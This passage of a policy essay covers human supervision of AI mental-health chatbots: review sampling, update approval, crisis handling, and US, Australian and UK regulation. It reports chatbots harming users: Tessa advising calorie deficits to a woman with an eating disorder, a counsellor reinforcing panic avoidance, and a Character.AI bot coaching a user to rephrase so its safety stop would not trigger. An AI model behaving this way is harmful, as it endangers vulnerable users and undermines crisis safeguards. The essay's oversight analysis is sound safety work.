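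A serious weakness of the proposal, which its authors partly acknowledge, is that biological plausibility draws on decades of physiology, while no comparable science of alignment exists yet. The proposal would also let developers choose their own measures, although regulators could set minimum expectations. A company could therefore present a well-structured case based on measures that make its product look good. The analogy with human supervision isn't conclusive either, because the evidence that supervision improves clients' outcomes is weak.

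An operator can now use software to compare each user's early and recent messages every month. The software could look for changes in how often she goes out, whom she mentions and how often she asks the counsellor to make a decision for her. A clinician would then read several conversations from the users who had changed most. Nobody has yet shown how accurately software can detect such changes, so clinicians should also read some histories chosen at random.

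### Approving an update

The AMIE study shows how easily the model behind a service can change. After 50 of the 100 conversations, the researchers replaced Gemini 2.5 Pro with the faster Gemini 2.5 Flash because responses were slow. They expected only a minimal loss of performance, and no physician had to stop a conversation with either model. But each model was used in only about 50 conversations, so the upper limit on the rate of interruptions is about 6% for each, twice the limit for the whole study.

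Tessa, a chatbot that the US National Eating Disorders Association offered to the public, is a more worrying case. The company operating it added generative AI without the association's knowledge or approval, according to Briefly's *AI Therapy Skipped the Most Important Step*. Tessa then recommended calorie deficits and regular body fat measurements to a woman who had long struggled with an eating disorder.

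An operator can match the approval process to the type of change. Correcting a spelling mistake needs no clinical review. A change to the counsellor's instructions, memory or risk thresholds should be tested on the full set of simulated clients, and a new underlying model should go through every check that the first version did. An operator that rents its model from another company also needs a contract that forbids the supplier from changing the model without notice.

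Tests with simulated clients are easy to repeat. Weilnhammer and colleagues audited each chatbot with 90 conversations, and an operator could run that many before every release. But if a new fault appears in one conversation in 100, there is about a 40% chance that none of the 90 will show it. The operator should therefore run the set several times and add conversations based on faults that reviewers found in its own service.

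The next step is to give the new version to a small, randomly chosen share of users. Grow Therapy does this, comparing new instructions with the current ones on quality, safety and clients' progress. Such comparisons need a lot of data. If 0.5% of conversations contain harmful advice and the operator wants an 80% chance of detecting a rise to 1%, reviewers would have to judge about 4,700 conversations from each version. That would take clinicians nearly 1,600 hours. A model can do most of the scoring if clinicians check a sample from both versions, since its scores may be biased towards the new version's style.

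Someone with clinical responsibility should be able to block the release of a new version, and should not report to the person whose bonus depends on that release. NHS services similarly separate supervision from line management. The operator should also keep the previous version ready to restore and warn users before any change they are likely to notice.

### Stepping in without losing the user's trust

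Services respond differently when their software detects a crisis. Therabot displays a flashing button that connects the user to emergency services or a crisis line, while a member of the care team calls or texts. The conversation continues even if the user ignores the button and refuses the calls. Jacobson told Hepburn that he would rather people kept something they were already willing to use, and that cutting them off could have serious consequences. Clare's safety system directs the user to crisis services and blocks further use of the app, according to Olisaeloka and colleagues. Grow Therapy pauses the conversation until the therapist restores it.

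No trial has compared continuing the conversation with pausing it. Continuing is easier to justify when someone is on duty to make the call, as in the Therabot trial. Without that person, the user may go on relying on a system that has already classified the situation as beyond its capability. Pausing makes more sense when the alert goes to a therapist who knows the client, although the therapist can't respond while asleep.

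Another drawback of blocking is that users may learn to avoid the words that trigger it. Hepburn found that a Character.AI companion chatbot stopped when she used particular terms, and that it suggested rephrasing to avoid this. It didn't stop when she expressed the same kind of distress in language from a Therabot conversation. A user who has learned which words end the conversation may hide her worst thoughts from the service, even if it is the only one she talks to.

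Much of the damage that supervision does to trust probably comes from surprise. Before the first conversation, the operator should tell users who may read the transcripts, what will prompt someone to contact them and what that person can do. This may discourage some disclosures, but a user who believes that nobody is reading will feel betrayed when a stranger phones about something she wrote. Participants in the smoking study knew from the consent form that staff would read their conversations.

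Most corrections are less urgent and call for a different tone. A clinician might write to the woman who avoids supermarkets: "I'm Priya, one of the psychologists who check this service. The counsellor suggested shopping online when you were having panic attacks. That can be a relief, but over several weeks it usually makes panic harder to shift. Could we talk about a first short trip?" Here the clinician admits the service's mistake, doesn't blame the woman for following the advice and suggests a next step.

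The operator must also correct the counsellor. If Priya recommends a short trip and the counsellor tells the woman that evening that she is right to stay at home, the woman has to choose between the advice of a stranger and that of a counsellor she has trusted for two months. An engineer should add the new plan to the counsellor's instructions before Priya sends her message, and a clinician should read the next few conversations to check that the counsellor follows it.

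### A supervision plan

For a service with 100,000 conversations a week, a reasonable plan might divide clinicians' reading as follows. The figures assume that clinicians spend ten minutes on each conversation and read four conversations from each user whose history they review.

| What clinicians read | Number a week | Hours |
|---|---|---|
| Conversations flagged for danger | 2,440 | 407 |
| Random sample of all other conversations | 300 | 50 |
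| Conversations from users with the strongest alliance | 300 | 50 |
| Histories of individual users | 100 | 67 |
| Total | | 574 |

At £40 an hour, this would cost about 23p per conversation, excluding extra night staff. Clinicians on duty would see the most urgent flags within 15 minutes and the others within a day. Each week the reviewers would meet the engineers, agree on changes and check whether the previous week's changes had worked. The clinical lead would publish the number of serious faults found and how long each took to fix.

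The operator can use alliance scores to help decide whose conversations to read. Users would complete the WAI-SR every four weeks, on a form outside the chat, along with questions about symptoms and daily life. Because nobody has established a score at which attachment becomes risky, the operator could begin by reading the conversations of the 20% of users with the highest bond scores.

| Alliance | Symptoms and daily life | What the service does |
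|---|---|---|
| High | Improving | Samples the user's conversations more often than average |
| High | Not improving | Has a clinician read the user's history within a week |
| Low | Improving | Samples at the ordinary rate |
| Low | Not improving | Contacts the user and offers human help |

The woman with panic attacks belongs in the second row, because her answers about daily life show that she has stopped going to the office. A clinician who reads her first conversation and three later ones should see why.

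A high alliance score can justify more review but never less. The operator should not use it to close a complaint, lower a user's risk rating or approve an update. If alliance scores rise after an update while symptoms stay the same, reviewers should compare transcripts from the two versions and count how often each version disagreed with the user.

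## Who is answerable under law and professional rules

A clinician who supervises a trainee shares responsibility for the trainee's clients. If a trainee gave the woman with panic attacks bad advice and the supervisor missed it, the woman could complain to the licensing board about both and, in many places, sue both. If an AI counsellor gave her the same advice, she would find it much harder to know whom to complain to. US states have recently passed many laws on AI and mental health, but most concern what companies may offer or claim, or what a chatbot must do when a user mentions suicide.

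### Who could take the supervisor's place

A supervisor can see and correct a trainee's work, and may lose her own licence if she neglects this duty. A therapist whose client also uses an AI counsellor is in a partly similar position if she can monitor it. A therapist at Grow Therapy can switch off the AI coach for one client or for all of them, according to Scult and colleagues, but she can't correct a coach that is encouraging a client's avoidance.

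The company that runs the service can do more because it can read conversations across all its users, change the instructions and withdraw a faulty version. It is closest to the supervisor, although it has no professional licence to lose. The developer of the underlying model can correct a fault for everyone, but may never see the conversations if another company rents the model.

When someone confides in ChatGPT, the developer also runs the service and no clinician is involved. The courts may still hold the developer liable, and Adam Raine's parents have sued OpenAI. But people can sue only after the harm has happened and someone has noticed it. The woman who avoids supermarkets may never sue, because she believes the counsellor helped her.

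### What the Illinois law forbids

Illinois's *Wellness and Oversight for Psychological Resources Act* (Public Act 104-0054) took effect in August 2025. It forbids any person or company to provide, advertise or offer therapy to the public in the state, including through AI, unless a licensed professional conducts it. Therapy here means services to diagnose, treat or improve someone's mental or behavioural health.

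The Act also limits how licensed professionals use AI. They may not let it:

- make independent therapeutic decisions
- communicate therapeutically with clients
- produce treatment recommendations or plans without their review and approval
- detect emotions or mental states.

Only the third of these becomes lawful if a professional reviews the output. The definition of therapeutic communication includes offering reassurance or empathy to someone in distress, so a therapist can't give her clients a chatbot that comforts them between sessions, even if they agree and she reads every word afterwards.

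The therapist may use AI for administrative work, such as scheduling and billing, and for supplementary work, such as keeping notes, finding referrals and analysing anonymised data on clients' progress. She keeps "full responsibility for all interactions, outputs, and data use". If the AI uses recordings or transcripts of sessions, she must tell the client in writing what the AI is for and obtain specific consent. A client who accepts general terms of use has not given that consent.

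The state's Department of Financial and Professional Regulation can investigate suspected violations and, after a hearing, impose a penalty of up to $10,000 for each one. The Act doesn't define how to count violations. The maximum penalty for offering a chatbot to 1,000 people could therefore be $10,000 if that were one violation, or $10 million if each person counted separately.

### Whom it leaves out and what it leaves unclear

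The Act exempts religious counselling, peer support, and self-help materials that don't claim to offer therapy. It doesn't mention general-purpose chatbots. A company would probably break the law by advertising one as a therapist, but if it merely allows people to talk to the chatbot about their panic attacks, it has a good argument that it isn't offering therapy. The Act's definition of a licensed professional excludes physicians, so it is unclear how the Act applies to psychiatrists.

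Grow Therapy's monitored coach seems hard to reconcile with the ban on therapeutic communication, although the company describes it as coaching. Yet the same client could have a similar conversation with ChatGPT that no clinician would see.

Clinicians also face uncertainty about simpler tools. In *Artificial Intelligence in Mental Health Services Under Illinois Public Act 104‐0054*, Szoke, Pridgen and Held ask whether an AI summary of a session becomes therapeutic communication if it repeats the homework the therapist set, and whether a text message praising the client for finishing it does too. More seriously, software that listens to a session and warns the therapist that a client may be suicidal could count as detecting a mental state, which the Act bans even with consent. An operator that scans conversations for danger, or for signs that a user is going out less, would need legal advice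 on the same point.

The Act has no exemption for research either. A bill before the Illinois General Assembly, HB 5003, would exempt research at academic medical centres, but would require ethical approval, safety testing and real-time monitoring. The centre would also have to report serious adverse events to the state every year. A licensed professional would keep "ultimate clinical responsibility" for participants and would need to be available to intervene, which brings the bill closer than the Act to the human rule.

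However, the bill would allow AI only as a supplement to professional care, so a trial that offered a chatbot to people without a therapist might not qualify. The bill was in committee in late March 2026, according to LegiList's *HB 5003* (2026). ATA Action, the telehealth industry's lobby group, supported the bill but questioned why the exemption was so narrow (*IL HB 5003 Comment Letter*, 2026).

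### Nevada, Utah, California and New York

Counts of state bans on AI therapy differ because people disagree about what a ban is. *The 7 states that ban AI therapy chatbots* (Ruder, 2026) lists Colorado, Maine, Rhode Island, Tennessee, Vermont, Illinois and Nevada. Tennessee's law, however, only bars companies from advertising or representing AI as a qualified mental health professional. *state laws on ai therapy and mental-health chatbots* (Moen, 2026) lists six states with laws aimed at AI therapy, including Utah, which permits it, and omits Colorado and Maine. Moen, who writes for an app maker, included only laws whose text he could read on an official source.

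Nevada's law mainly restricts what companies may claim about their AI systems. A company may not state or imply that its system is a therapist, counsellor, psychiatrist or doctor, or offer a system "specifically programmed" to provide what would be professional mental health care if a person provided it. The maximum penalty is $15,000 per violation. Clinicians may not use AI in direct care, and schools may not use it as a counsellor.

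Rules about the claims a product makes cover some products that rules about licensed therapy might miss. CalMatters' *As AI ‘therapists’ dish out advice* (2026) describes a chatbot character called "Psychologist" that presents itself as an expert in empathy and active listening. But rules about claims don't affect a general-purpose chatbot that gives the same advice without making any such claim.

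Pennsylvania sued the developer Character.AI over false claims in May 2026, after a task force looked for chatbots posing as licensed professionals. White (2026) reports in *As Pennsylvania cracks down on AI* that chatbots on five other sites also gave false Pennsylvania medical licence numbers when a reporter asked. On some sites, the reporter had first described a doctor for the chatbot to play, so a company might argue that the user created the claim.

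Utah regulates mental health chatbots instead of banning them. A chatbot must disclose that it is AI before use, when a user returns after seven days away, and whenever a user asks. The company may not sell users' health information or messages, or use their messages to target advertisements. A company that files a safety policy with the state gains a legal defence, which encourages it to write down how it will protect users. The maximum penalty is only $2,500 per violation.

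California nearly adopted a law like the one in Illinois. SB 903 passed the Assembly by 74 votes to 1 and the Senate by 40 to 0, but Governor Gavin Newsom vetoed it on 30 September 2026 (LegiScan, *CA SB903*, 2026). The state relies mainly on rules for companion chatbots. SB 243 (2025) requires these chatbots to disclose that they aren't human and to follow safety rules when users show signs of distress or suicidal thoughts, according to StateScoop's *newsom vetoes ai safety bill aimed at companion chatbots*. Operators must also report how they handle such situations.

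A newer California law, SB 1119, requires independent child safety audits of companion chatbots. It also allows a child who suffers actual harm from a violation, or a parent acting on the child's behalf, to sue (WilmerHale's *California Finalizes Next Wave of State AI and Privacy Regulation* (2026)). Of the measures in these state laws, the audits come closest to outside supervision, but they concern children, and the woman with panic attacks is an adult.

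New York law also requires companion chatbots to tell users that they are talking to AI and to refer anyone who expresses suicidal thoughts to a crisis service. The law covers systems that simulate a continuing human relationship, so it may apply to a general-purpose chatbot that remembers its users.

These state laws could be short-lived, because President Trump has warned states not to regulate AI. But six months later, some states were increasingly regulating it (Levy, 2026, *Trump tried to block state AI regulations*).

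### Medical device regulators

Device regulators assess whether a product has a medical purpose and, if so, whether it is safe and effective. Australia's Therapeutic Goods Administration has taken one of the clearest positions on general-purpose models. Williams and colleagues report that it considers that they may be medical devices when used for a medical purpose. Developers then have to either prevent people from seeking health support through their products or show that the products are safe for it.

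Both options are difficult. A user who asks for help with her shopping may not mention panic until the fifth message, and a model that then refused to continue could leave her without support. A developer that chose to demonstrate safety would need evidence about long conversations, and each new version of the model would make some of that evidence out of date. Still, the Australian position puts the burden on the company that can change the model, which most of the state laws don't do for general-purpose chatbots.

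In the US and the UK, the maker's intended purpose for a product matters more. In November 2025, an advisory committee of the US Food and Drug Administration (FDA) discussed mental health devices that use generative AI, none of which the agency had authorised at that time. The committee considered hypothetical products, including a prescription chatbot for adults with depression. Products that makers offer only for general wellness largely fall outside the FDA's device rules, so a company can avoid those rules by limiting its claims to wellness.

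The UK's Medicines and Healthcare products Regulatory Agency (MHRA) published guidance on digital mental health technology in February 2025. Under this guidance, software can count as a medical device if its maker intends it to diagnose, treat or monitor a condition and it does more than provide simple information. The agency has also said that a general-purpose language model is unlikely to qualify if its developer makes no medical claims for it.

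| Regime | Must a human review conversations? | Must anyone report harm? | Does it reach general-purpose chatbots? | Does it address emotional dependence? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Illinois | No, but AI may not counsel clients | No | Only if offered as therapy | No |
| Nevada | No, but clinicians may not use AI in direct care | No | Only if presented as a therapist or programmed for mental health care | No |
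| Utah | No | No | Generally not | No |
| California | No | Partly, on suicidal users | If they count as companion chatbots | Partly, through break reminders for children |
| New York | No | No | If they simulate a continuing relationship | Only through reminders that the chatbot is AI |
| Australia | No general rule | Yes, for medical devices | Possibly | No specific rule |
| FDA and MHRA | Depends on the product | Yes, for medical devices | Only with an intended medical purpose | No specific rule |

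None of these regimes clearly covers the woman who avoids supermarkets. She never mentions suicide, so the crisis rules don't apply, and she knows she is talking to a machine, so disclosure tells her nothing new. If her counsellor is a medical device, its maker has to report serious incidents, but someone first has to recognise two months of kind but bad advice as an incident.

### What professional bodies advise

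The American Psychological Association addressed dependence more directly in a November 2025 health advisory. It warned people not to substitute generative AI chatbots or wellness apps for a qualified professional, and called for measures to prevent unhealthy relationships with these tools. Separately, Scult and colleagues note that the association's 2025 guidance emphasises substantive oversight by clinicians.

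Professional guidance can influence what a court or licensing board expects of a psychologist, but it doesn't bind a software company. A psychologist who recommends an AI counsellor should therefore record why she chose it, what she told the client about its limits and how she will check on its use. The company should name the person clinically responsible for the system and give users a way to contact that person outside the chat.

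### The dispute over bans

Supporters of strict laws argue that only a licensed person can be properly accountable. *California Legislature Moves to Ban Dangerous AI Therapy Bots*, from the Office of Senator Steve Padilla, describes SB 903 as ensuring that trained professionals, not algorithms, conduct mental health care. In another statement from his office, Padilla accepts AI as a tool for professionals but says "it cannot be the professional itself". A therapist who harms a client can lose her livelihood, while a company may be able to pay a fine and keep operating.

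The argument is strong where a clinician makes the decisions, but weaker where she only signs for a system that she can't inspect or change. Her signature gives the client someone to blame, but the advice is no safer unless she has the time to read conversations and the power to correct the AI counsellor. Her licence also does little to protect the client if masking keeps them from complaining.

Professionals have an interest in these laws too. The Illinois law is partly meant to protect the jobs of the state's behavioural health providers, according to National Law Review's *Illinois Bans AI Therapy, Preserves Human Oversight in Care* (2025). Associations of psychologists, family therapists and behavioural health services sponsored SB 903 (California Board of Behavioral Sciences' *Bill Analysis* (2026)). Their interest doesn't make them wrong, but legislators should ask what happens to people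 who can't find a therapist. Nearly a third of Californians live in areas with too few providers, according to Padilla's own press release.

Critics say bans remove the supervised products and leave the unsupervised ones. Szoke and colleagues would let consenting patients use an AI tool that has strong evidence of safety and benefit. They suggest adapting a standard that psychologists developed in the 1990s. A treatment was "well-established" if at least two independent randomised trials, or strong studies of single cases, showed that it was at least as good as an established treatment. It was "possibly efficacious" if it had only one trial, or several by the same team.

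By that standard, Therabot and Kai, with one published randomised trial each, would be "possibly efficacious" at most. The standard assumes that therapists follow a fixed manual, so it would also need a rule for updates to AI counsellors. A regulator could require a new trial only if tests after a major change showed that the counsellor responds substantially differently.

Whether banning a service reduces harm depends on where its users go. Suppose a purpose-built service seriously harms 10 in every 1,000 users, and general-purpose chatbots seriously harm 20. If a ban displaces 1,000 users, it reduces harm only if fewer than 500 of them switch to those chatbots. If 300 switch, about 6 are seriously harmed instead of 10, but if 800 switch, about 16 are. These invented figures leave out people who lose a service that was helping them and find nothing else, so a real ban would need a stronger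 case.

There is little evidence on whether people switch to general-purpose chatbots when a law makes a purpose-built one unavailable. Scult and colleagues say that, in their experience, clients generally recognise the benefits of a supervised coach over a general-purpose chatbot. But this is a company's impression of people who had access to its coach, so it is weak evidence of what they would do without it. The Associated Press reported in 2025 that the chatbot Ash had blocked users in Illinois. This shows that a ban can remove a purpose-built product, but not what its users did next.

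Researchers could test whether the Illinois ban moves people to general-purpose chatbots by surveying distressed adults there and in similar states without a ban. If the share using these chatbots rose from 20% to 30% in Illinois and from 20% to 27% elsewhere, the ban might account for about 3 percentage points of the Illinois rise. The survey should also ask whether people found a therapist, because a fall in use of the banned apps wouldn't show whether people had switched to a therapist or to ChatGPT.
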